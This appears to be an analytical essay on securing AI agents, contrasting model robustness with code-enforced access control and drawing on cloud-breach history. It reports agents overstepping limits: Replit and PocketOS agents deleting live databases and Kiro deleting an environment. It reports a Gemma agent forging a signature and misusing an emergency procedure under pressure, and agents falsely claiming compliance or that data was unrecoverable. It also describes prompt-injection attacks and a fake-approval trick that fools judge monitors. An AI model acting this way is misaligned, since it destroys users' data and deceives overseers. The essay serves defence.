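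The zeros in the browser rows led The Decoder to publish an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If attacks fail in all 129 scenarios, one can be 95% confident that they would succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of scenarios from the same source. This bound does not apply to attacks from a different source. Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of Opus 5 in Claude Code with similar safeguards, which found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), then reported that a targeted attack on the same model and mode succeeded in 60–80% of a small number of runs.

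### What a small rate adds up to

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

```
P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The observed figures were 33.6% and 63.0%. Such a gap usually arises because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If attacks succeeded 47% of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average would be 4.7%, but even a thousand attempts at each would break only that one scenario. Attempts can also fail together because they rely on the same idea, which the model has learned to resist.

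Opus 5's computer-use result is close to this imaginary case. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, and all of them fell in one of the fourteen scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If success had been equally likely in every scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

The gap is therefore only partly good news, because a company deploys its agent in a particular scenario, where the rate may differ from the average. If its accounts agent resembles the weak scenario, the relevant rate is 7.5%, and an attacker who finds that out will concentrate on it. The company would learn little from the published average about whether this applies to its agent.

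Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets. At 0.2% per attempt, 10,000 planted messages would produce about 20 successes:

```
10,000 × 0.002 = 20
```

This expected number is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, though dependence affects whether the successes could fall on twenty companies or mostly on one. The calculation assumes that the messages work as well as the benchmark's attacks and that the agents are as robust as Opus 5. If each success led to one fraudulent payment of $9,500, the attacker would collect $190,000 for the cost of sending some email. A check against a protected list of approved accounts would stop all twenty payments, and it would work just as well if the attacker sent ten million messages.

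### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Access control cannot enforce every rule. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program run and can stop it can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule for which every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone later. "Send nothing after the user withdraws access" is a safety property because the first email sent after the withdrawal permanently violates it.

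No record of past actions can prove a violation of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation might still arrive later. The rule is therefore not a safety property.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents. Ray's monitor is a gate that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it. A good gate must be sound, meaning no prohibited action gets through, and transparent, meaning it never interferes with an agent that is following the rules. Ray proves that a gate can be both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which histories of actions are still acceptable. The proof assumes that the gate has correct answers to the factual questions in the rule.

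One limit on enforcement is stricter for agents. Some monitors for ordinary programs can delay an action, so they could enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrived. Ray's gate must allow or refuse each call when the agent makes it, and it can't take back a payment it has allowed. A company could avoid this problem by requiring confirmation before payment, which turns the rule into a safety property.

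A cap on payments is Ray's example of a rule that a gate can check exactly. It limits the total that the agent may send to any one recipient in a day:

```
allow transfer(recipient, v) on day w
    if and only if  spent[recipient, w] + v ≤ cap
```

The gate needs a running total for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent can't alter. This rule also closes the gap in the accounts agent's original limit, which applied to each invoice separately. A daily cap of $10,000 per recipient would allow the first $9,500 invoice and block the second.

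Ray also asks whether a program can check the rules themselves. A useful check is whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a typing error might set a cap too high for any payment to reach. Ray proves that no program can always answer this for rules with unrestricted counters. A program can do so for a narrower language that includes caps, quotas and withdrawn access, though the worst cases may take a long time. A company that wants rules a program can check therefore has a reason to keep the rule language simple.

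### When the rule needs a judge

Another of Ray's examples is "never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list". This is also a safety property, because a single forbidden email breaks it as soon as it is sent. A gate can check exactly whether the recipient is on the list. But deciding whether a message contains personal data requires interpreting the text, and any person or program that does this will make mistakes. A name and phone number in a signature may be harmless, while a sentence about "the colleague who is off for chemotherapy" may identify someone without naming them.

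A model judge is then a statistical test. It gives each action a score for how likely it is to break the rule, and the gate blocks actions that score at or above a threshold θ. Two error rates follow:

```
false blocks:  α(θ) = Pr[ score ≥ θ | the action is allowed ]
misses:        β(θ) = Pr[ score < θ | the action is prohibited ]
```

Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more violations but also stops more legitimate work. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, any miss rate a company accepts sets a minimum rate of false blocks for all rules that use the same information. Combining several judges that use the same text doesn't get around this limit, but adding a judge that is given new information, such as who asked for the email, may.

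Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. With its threshold set to keep misses below 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of the attackers' goals and blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With a target of 5%, the method set every judge's threshold so low that the judge blocked every instruction.

Judges are probably better than these figures suggest. The method sets the threshold on half of the data. That half contains 17 or 18 attackers' goals, but the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, however good the judge is. The judges also saw the instructions without context. In a separate test, Ray gave smaller models pairs of cases with the same action, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised action as more suspicious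 in 97% of pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in 56%, little better than guessing.

Setting a threshold this way does produce a guarantee of a limited kind. If future violations resemble the sample, the average chance that a run of the agent includes a violation stays below a chosen level δ. An attacker can destroy the resemblance by adding text that lowers the judge's score. Suppose such text raises the miss rate by at most η at each step, and a run has H steps. The guarantee then weakens to:

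```
chance of an unsafe run ≤ min(1, δ + H × η)
```

For a run of 20 steps with δ at 5% and η at 20 percentage points, the sum is 4.05, so the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. An η of that size is realistic. When Ray inserted a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested. The claim was not tailored to any particular judge.

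The trade-off also appeared when a judge controlled a running agent. Over 949 runs, a strict judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lenient judge blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a drop that could be due to chance. In another 389 runs, the strict judge prevented 34 attacks, but five attacks succeeded that had failed without it, because a blocked agent tries something else. Ray therefore argues that developers should rerun the agent with the judge in place, since scores on recorded actions can't show this effect.

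### The case for relying on the model

Supporters of robust models can point to the rapid fall in successful browser attacks without safeguards, from 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 in May 2026 to 3.7% on Opus 5 in July. The tests also favour the attacker. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 card that real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and that each further attempt increases the chance of detection. Employers have no guarantee that a clerk will never fall for a fraud. They accept some losses and insure against others, and a model that errs less often than the clerk would be an improvement.

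A model is also more flexible than a list of approved accounts. If a genuine supplier changes banks, the model could look into the change, whereas the payment service rejects the new account until someone adds it to the list.

The most persuasive argument for training is that a model with good judgement may avoid harms that no formal rule covers. For example, the accounts agent might forward a complaint about a manager to that same manager, or pay a disputed invoice in full the day before a court hearing. Access control would allow both actions, because both recipients are approved and the payment is under the cap. The company could add a rule after each case, but it can't list all such cases in advance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than recent ones to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it has been given. If that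 holds up in use, it prevents harm that a payment gateway would let through.

Advocates of enforcement can accept most of this, but they object to relying on a low failure rate where a guarantee is available. Blocking payments to unapproved accounts takes a list and a few lines of code, and the main drawback is delays for genuine suppliers. With that check in place, the company no longer has to know how good the attackers are. The comparison with a clerk is also less favourable to the model than it looks, because an email that deceives one copy of a model is likely to deceive the others.

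The rates also don't fall steadily. VentureBeat reported a rate of 5.9% for Mythos Preview in May 2026, and two months later the rate for Mythos 5 was 29.7% on what appears to be the same browser test. Safeguards reduced the Mythos 5 rate to zero, but a company relying on the model alone would have become less safe by upgrading. Even the optimistic article in The Decoder cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

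Access control also fails in practice, because administrators misconfigure permissions and programmers leave bugs, so its guarantees depend on the work done to make their assumptions hold. But a wrong permission is a specific error, and once someone finds and corrects it, every attack that depended on it stops working. When a model follows a planted email, its developer can train it on that email and others like it, but then has to test it again to find out how far the training generalized.

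Access control protects against different parts of an attack than instructions and training do. Suppose a planted email deceives the accounts agent once in 500 attempts. If the attacker wants money sent to a new account, the payment service blocks the transfer and the company loses no money. If he wants the agent to reveal contract prices in an ordinary reply to an approved supplier whose mailbox he controls, the payment service's list and cap do not apply, and the company relies on the agent being deceived only once in 500 attempts.

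## How often do agents break rules given only in words?

An agent can break a rule without any attacker. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) put a written policy in the system prompt and gave agents ordinary tasks. The agents violated the policy at least once in between 20% and 52% of the tasks. Ordinary program code could have refused every call counted as a violation.

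### Policies in the prompt

Researchers can count violations only if the rules are clear enough to check against an agent's actions. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 68 (85%) state no verifiable requirement. Of these, 49 give the agent no rules and expect it to follow common sense. The other 19 set goals such as refusing "anything unsafe" without explaining what is unsafe. Only seven of the 80 clearly contain checkable rules.

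The team then tested agents in three settings. One agent handles bookings for airline customers, some of whom ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. Another is a voice assistant in a car, and the third works with medical records. The system prompt always contained the whole policy. The researchers ran each agent once with only that prompt to enforce the policy, and once with added code that checked every tool call and blocked any that broke a rule.

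| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, policy in prompt only | Tasks completed, policy in prompt only | Tasks completed, with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The code checks reduced violations to zero by design, since they block every call that would count as one. The medical agent broke a rule in 23% of tasks when it had eight specific tools, and in 39% when it had to compose its own web requests instead. The study's highest violation rates, 62% and 78%, come from a separate set of medical tasks in which the user tries to manipulate the agent.

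Upgrading the airline agent from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut its violation rate from 52% to 20%, although the researchers couldn't classify another 10% of GPT-5's runs. Both models are old, and current ones probably do better. The rates also include some runs in which the agent merely failed to supply information that a check needed, such as a customer's ID, so not every violation would have harmed someone.

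### A flown flight cannot be cancelled

The airline's policy forbids the agent to cancel a booking once the customer has flown any part of it. In the benchmark, this rule is a sentence in the prompt. Suppose a customer flew from Boston to Denver on Monday and asks on Wednesday to cancel the whole trip. The agent has to look up the booking, notice that the first flight has happened, remember the rule and apply it to a customer who may have a good reason for asking. If it fails at any of these steps, the airline loses the fare, because the cancellation function cancels whatever booking it receives.

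The airline could put the rule in that function instead:

```
function cancel_booking(booking_id):
    booking = database.find(booking_id)
    if booking.customer != session.customer:
        refuse "This booking belongs to another customer."
    if any flight in booking has status "flown":
        refuse "The customer has already flown part of this trip."
    database.cancel(booking)
```

The agent can still forget the rule, but the booking now stays in place. The agent also receives the reason for the refusal and can pass it on to the customer.

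Web developers learned long ago to put such checks on the server. A browser runs on the user's own machine, so hiding the "Cancel" button for flown trips doesn't stop a user from writing the cancellation request by hand. Hiding the button still saves honest users a pointless click, but the server has to check each request as if the page had checked nothing. An agent's model is like the browser, and a rule in its prompt is like the hidden button. The rule saves the agent from trying things that won't work, but it offers no protection when the agent tries them anyway.

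The agent must not control the facts this check relies on, just as it must not control the list of approved accounts, so the code above takes the customer's identity from the login session. Hong and colleagues instead had the agent supply the customer's ID as an extra input, which the check compared with the ticket owner's ID. This catches many honest mistakes, but an agent can still pass the check by supplying the ticket owner's ID, whoever it is talking to.

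### What enforcement does to the agent's work

In the Carnegie Mellon tests, agents that ran into refusals finished more tasks in every setting, though the airline agent's gain could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal stops the agent from ending the task with a wrong action, and that the error message helps it find a permitted one.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, found a small cost instead. Their system checks each call against a policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also verify mathematical proofs. The policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions:

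```
allow the call  if and only if  at least one permit applies
                                and every requirement holds
                                and no prohibition applies
                                and no check ended in an error
```

Because of the last condition, missing data leads to a refusal. A requirement can also refer to earlier events, such as the customer confirming this exact exchange. The researchers proved that for every possible history of events, the program allows a call only if the formal policy does. The proof doesn't show that the formal policy matches the English one. A language model drafted the Lean rules and people corrected them, so any mistake they missed would remain in the formal policy.

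The tests of LeanGuard used five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, as customer service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that went through and changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%). With LeanGuard, no such calls went through. The 2% rate is far below the rates in the Carnegie Mellon study, probably in large part because it leaves out forbidden calls that changed nothing. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. Most often, the agent lacked the authority to make the call, as when it tried to change an order before the customer had confirmed. Many other calls came too early or went to tools that belong to the customer.

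The message LeanGuard gave when it blocked a call affected the results. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard. Completion fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop, when the message stated only that the call had not run. When the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, completion was 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate without LeanGuard. Some agents that got no explanation repeated the blocked call. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions without explanations, and 144 calls for 104 actions with them.

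The policy itself can reduce an agent's usefulness far more than the checking does. In a second benchmark, which includes attacks, the researchers let agents read the customer's records and public data but change nothing. Attacks mostly failed, but agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%, because many of those tasks required a change.

### How many rules fit into code?

Hong and colleagues also reviewed their three agents' policies rule by rule. They excluded sentences that only give information or that no agent could act on, which left 126 requirements, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Of those 93, 88 need only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs, requiring the user to press a confirmation button, or showing a fixed message instead of one the model writes. The other five need more elaborate methods that track the order of events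 or the movement of data.

The remaining rules fall into four groups:

| Kind of rule | Example for the accounts agent | Why code can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and manner | Be courteous to suppliers who complain | Courtesy depends on how a person reads the message |
| No unsupported claims | Don't promise a payment date that nobody has confirmed | A program would have to recognise every way of making a promise |
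| Conversation procedure | Ask who is calling before asking about the invoice | The steps are in free text, not in tool calls |
| Common sense | Offer a discount only if the supplier asks for one | "Asks" can take many forms |

Developers can sometimes replace a rule given only in words with one that code can enforce. The airline's policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer has typed the word "compensation". That is easy to check, but it also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble". The agent could also still promise compensation in a message, since the check covers only the tool.

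The 74% is a rough guide at best. The share ranges from 60% of the medical rules to 94% of the car assistant's, and the medical policy is artificial because language models generated it, partly through an automated hazard analysis. The researchers also left ten of the enforceable medical rules out of their tests because writing the checks required medical knowledge they didn't have.

A more serious limit for companies is that these agents have narrow jobs. In all five benchmarks with verifiable rules that apply across tasks, the agents have a fixed set of tools, such as ones for booking or cancelling flights. An agent with access to a company's mail, files and payments does many more kinds of work, and the share of its rules that can be written as code could be much lower.

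### Why agents break rules they have been given

Some rules are too vague to follow consistently. Hong and colleagues found inconsistent readings of privacy in a benchmark for sales agents. In one task, the agent should refuse to say whether a potential customer counts as qualified, "considering recent discussions", but in another it should answer almost the same question. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, kept the model fixed and varied the quality of its instructions, and reports that consistent instructions predicted better instruction following. But the better versions also had clearer tool descriptions and stronger safeguards, so the effect of clear wording alone is hard to isolate. Bousetouane's company, ProofAgent.ai, develops tools for this kind of evaluation.

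A clear rule may conflict with the task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, built 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule. Nobody is available to grant an exception, so the agent has to stop short and report back. The researchers put the rule either in an internal document or in the user's request. They also ran each task with and without pressure to finish, which consisted of instructions to keep going and up to six automatic reminders. These are the average violation rates for 12 open models:

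| Where the agent finds the rule | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents had nearly always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure where the rule was in a document, its text had appeared before the agent first used a work tool, and in 89% of a sample the agent had stated the rule in its reasoning. In one run, a research grant needed two signatures and had one. The agent, a Gemma model from Google, tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, but the tool blocked it. The agent then stopped and reported the problem. After the second reminder, it noted that the emergency procedure was only for payments the bank had returned, and used that procedure anyway. When the rule was in the user's request, the same model followed it through all six reminders.

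The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without pressure, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of tasks, while the other six did so in at most 6.2%. Under pressure, the best model, GLM 5.3, broke them in 1.0%. So this weakness is avoidable, at least in these scenarios. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and since every task contains a conflict, the rates are a poor guide to how often agents would break rules on an average working day. Still, a company that keeps its payment rules in a policy file and tells its agent to clear all invoices by noon creates the same kind of conflict.

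Agents also struggle to follow long policies. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office work at fictional companies, with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts. One handbook required a manager's approval for certain items over $5,000. The junior analyst who had spent $7,500 on one such item also approved it. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, but mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared the item. A program that read the approver's job title from the staff directory would have rejected the approval.

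Most of the requirements concern work the agent had to do, and only 28% concern things it must not do, so the remaining 63.8% is not a rate of broken prohibitions. When the researchers forgave one missed requirement per attempt, the leading scores roughly doubled. They did not compare long handbooks with short ones, so the results don't show how much length contributed to the failures. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports more direct evidence from Dente, Satriani and Papotti, who found that coding agents break more structural constraints as requirements accumulate.

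Agents' reports of their own compliance are also unreliable. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed attempt ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Anyone who checks an agent's work by reading only its summary will miss such violations.

### Instructions that disappear

An instruction can also drop out of the model's input. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches that limit, the program running the agent usually has a model summarise the conversation, then continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

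In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, a personal agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting them anyway. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), she describes running to her computer because she couldn't stop the agent from her phone. A screenshot shows it continuing after she had written "Stop don't do anything". The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, and she concluded that the summary had left out the instruction. Another user suspected that instructions to be proactive were to blame, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had already deleted every such instruction she could find.

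Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox under a similar instruction. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

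More capable models also lose instructions when they summarize their earlier work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the prompt asked the models to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The lost rules don't explain the models' cheating, because it began before the first summary.

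The same researchers found that summaries in real coding sessions dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the work, which it can do without knowing what to avoid. The agent can also recover many facts about the product from its files, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. The quality of the work is therefore little indication of whether a prohibition has been lost.

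Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of such instructions by extracting them before compaction and attaching them to the summary. This is worth doing for rules that can only be given in words. The mail program could instead require the user to press a button before it deletes anything, and that requirement would hold however often the agent's conversation was shortened.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent deleted his live database anyway, "during a code freeze and shutdown", as he put it in a post of 18 July reproduced by The Stack. According to Nolan (2025), the agent wrote that it had ignored explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It also wrote, falsely, that he couldn't restore the database, TechTarget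 reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", in a post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The deletion was possible because the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live data.

A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem during a routine task. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken,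 including one against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them.

Such a confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model writes it afterwards in response to an accusation. The rule the model quoted mentions only commands for git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Any sensible reader would extend the rule to databases, but written rules leave gaps like this to the model's judgement.

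*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reports that the company later recovered all the data. Railway had made the mistake that web developers learned to avoid, which was to put a safeguard in the website but not on the server. A person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its request straight to the server, which deleted the volume at once. Railway has since moved the 48-hour delay to the server, where it applies to every deletion.

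## What did cloud security learn about permissions that are too broad?

PocketOS's coding agent could delete a live database because a token it found in a file allowed the deletion. Companies that use cloud computing have struggled for years with credentials that allow more than the job requires, and most of their remedies would also help with the accounts agent. The exception is removing permissions that logs show are unused, which suits a program that does the same work every week but not an agent whose tasks keep changing.

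### Roles, policies and credentials

A program in the cloud needs permission for almost everything it does, even reading a file that belongs to the company running it. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, a program usually acts under a role, an identity created for a particular job. Each role has its own access policy. The program uses a secret, called a credential, to prove with each request that it is acting in that role.

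Suppose the wholesale company runs a small program that copies paid invoices into an archive. AWS divides storage into buckets, which resemble top-level folders. The program would work under either of these policies:

```
narrow:  allow  read, write         on  bucket "paid-invoices"
broad:   allow  list, read, write   on  every bucket
```

AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, so under the narrow policy the program's credential can't be used to read staff files. The broad policy would allow this, even though the program's code never reads those files. Anyone who steals the credential can use every permission in the policy, including the ones the program never uses.

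Developers have a reason to grant broad permissions, because a missing permission makes the program fail and someone has to find out why, while an unneeded one causes no error. Sehgal, in *AI Agents are Recreating the Access Problems that Broke Early Cloud Security*, recalls that early cloud developers granted far more access than their tasks required, and that most teams then needed months or years to clean up. Sehgal, who runs P0 Security, a company that sells access controls, sees developers doing the same with agents because they can't predict every action an agent may need to take.

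Broad access is still normal. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, cites a January 2026 survey by CyberArk, another seller of access controls, in which 91% of 500 US security practitioners reported that at least half of their privileged access was always on. The figure measures standing access, not unused permissions, but always-on access is unused whenever nobody is doing the job that requires it.

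### Three commands at Capital One

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, began copying credit card applications from Capital One, a US bank, with data on about 100 million people. The bank ran a web application firewall, a program that inspects incoming web traffic for attacks, on servers it rented from AWS. A configuration mistake let an outsider trick the firewall into relaying requests to the AWS metadata service, which gives each server temporary credentials for its role (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019). The firewall became a confused deputy because it could reach a service that Thompson could not reach from outside. Security specialists call this technique server-side request forgery.

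Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, the FBI's account of the case, describes a file containing three commands:

1. The first obtained the credentials of the firewall's role.
2. The second used those credentials to list the bank's buckets, of which there were more than 700.
3. The third copied data from the buckets that the role could read.

Only the first command exploited a flaw. The other two were ordinary requests, and AWS carried them out because the role's policy allowed them. A firewall doesn't need to read credit card applications. If its role had allowed only what a firewall does, the same flaw would have given Thompson a credential of very little use. Instead she obtained about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers, along with names, addresses and credit histories. A jury convicted her in June 2022. Capital One paid an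 $80 million fine and settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

Amazon told KrebsOnSecurity that the misconfigured firewall had caused the breach, not AWS's underlying infrastructure. Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, thought AWS shared the blame. He pointed out that Google's cloud already required extra identifying information in requests to its metadata service, while AWS did not. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) gives his view some support. Thompson had scanned AWS customers' servers for this kind of mistake and copied data from more than 30 organisations. When that many customers make the same mistake, a safer default is likely to help more than better instructions.

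### Credentials that expire

AWS later added a hardened version of the metadata service, which requires a program to request a session token and attach it to its request for credentials. A flaw like the one in Capital One's firewall usually lets an attacker choose where a request goes, but not attach the token. Wiz, a cloud security company, concludes that the hardened version would have stopped Thompson from getting the credentials through that flaw.

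The equivalent for the accounts agent is to keep credentials where it can't fetch them, since a planted email could lead it to forward anything it can read. The payment gateway already does this with the bank password. Coding agents, however, can often reach credentials. O'Reilly describes a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that automatically loaded tool settings from any project a developer opened. If the setup let the agent inherit the developer's credentials, the flaw could give the agent the developer's full access to AWS.

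Another remedy is to make credentials expire quickly. Capital One's credentials were already temporary, but that did not stop Thompson, because she could run the first command again to get new ones while the flaw remained open. The bank's logs show her using the role in March and again in April.

A 2025 theft from an AI chat product shows the same weakness. Companies used Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. Many also gave Drift a token for Salesforce, the service where they keep customer records. The Record reports that an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage site, from March to June 2025. The attacker later got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports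 that between 8 and 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

The tokens worked without Drift's model, so the attack would have succeeded even if the model had been immune to planted instructions.

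The stolen tokens included refresh tokens, which let the holder obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Short-lived access tokens alone would therefore not have locked the attacker out. According to a timeline published by Cloudflare (2025), itself a victim, the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying the data. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text.

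Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. About 4.5 days passed between the first login and the export, so if the weekly replacement fell at a random time, the chance that it would have interrupted the attack is:

```
4.5 / 7 ≈ 65%
```

This assumes the attacker could not steal the replacement too, which is doubtful while he still had access to Drift's systems. An attacker who expected the change could also have skipped the study and finished within minutes.

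Expiry would protect the accounts agent against a thief who copies its credential and uses it the next day. It would do little against prompt injection, because a planted email takes effect while the agent is working and its credential is valid. Short-lived access is also uncommon. O'Reilly cites a 2026 report by Delinea, which also sells access controls. In that report, 34% of organisations used long-lived credentials, 16% used access granted only when needed, and 74% considered standing access for agents and other programs necessary to keep their systems running.

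### Limits on the damage

A company can also set a ceiling on its roles. The security team writes a second policy that developers can't change, and a role may do only what both policies allow:

```
effective permissions = role's own policy ∩ ceiling
```

If a developer gives the archive program access to every bucket, a ceiling that excludes staff files still keeps the program out of those files. Ceilings suit agents well because whoever writes one only has to decide what no agent should ever do, not predict what an agent will need. The wholesale company could rule that no agent may delete backups, raise a payment limit or edit the list of approved accounts, whatever access a manager later grants. But a ceiling has to allow every legitimate task, so it can't stop an agent from acting on the bank-details email if updating those details is part of its job.

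Safe defaults address a different mistake. Companies used to expose files by accidentally making a bucket public, so AWS now blocks public access to new buckets by default. This would not have helped Capital One, whose buckets were private but open to the firewall's role. A safe default for an agent would be a new mail connection that can only read mail until someone enables sending. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells tools for containing attacks, told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". If he is right, agents often keep the settings they start with.

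Companies also contain damage by dividing their systems among separate cloud accounts. A role in one account can't reach data in another unless someone allows it. If Capital One had kept the applications in an account that the firewall's role couldn't reach, Thompson's third command could not have copied them. Larsen and colleagues report a similar limit in the Drift theft, where the attacker could reach only the Google email accounts that some customers had connected to Drift, not others at the same company. The wholesale company could likewise connect its agent to the supplier inbox but not to the rest of its mail.

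SC Media's *What zero-trust looks like for AI agents*, a commentary by the head of an access control company, advises keeping agents out of live systems unless a human explicitly approves. A coding agent can do much of its work on a test copy, but this common form of separation suits the accounts agent badly because paying suppliers requires the live system.

An outage at Amazon in December 2025 shows what can happen when an agent does reach a live system. It affected Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending. GeekWire relays the Financial Times' report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the outage lasted 13 hours. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs sign-off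 from two people, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

Amazon publicly disputed the report. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person making the change by hand. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the outage, and has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

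Both accounts can be true, since the role made the deletion possible and the agent may have chosen to carry it out. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, as Amazon argues, although an engineer might have looked for a less drastic repair first. The broad role removed the protection of review by two people, but because AWS is divided into regions, the damage was limited to one of 39. Amazon conceded, in response to a later Financial Times report about outages on its shopping site, that its systems had let one team's error have "broader impact than it should have". AI tools were involved in that incident, but Amazon says they did not cause it.

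### Logs tied to an identity

Cloud logs record which role made each request, when, and from what network address, and they helped after both thefts. Capital One matched the listing command in Thompson's file to an entry in its log, then found other requests by the same role from addresses that hid the requests' origin. Cloudflare reconstructed the attack against it from log entries that remained after the attacker deleted the export job.

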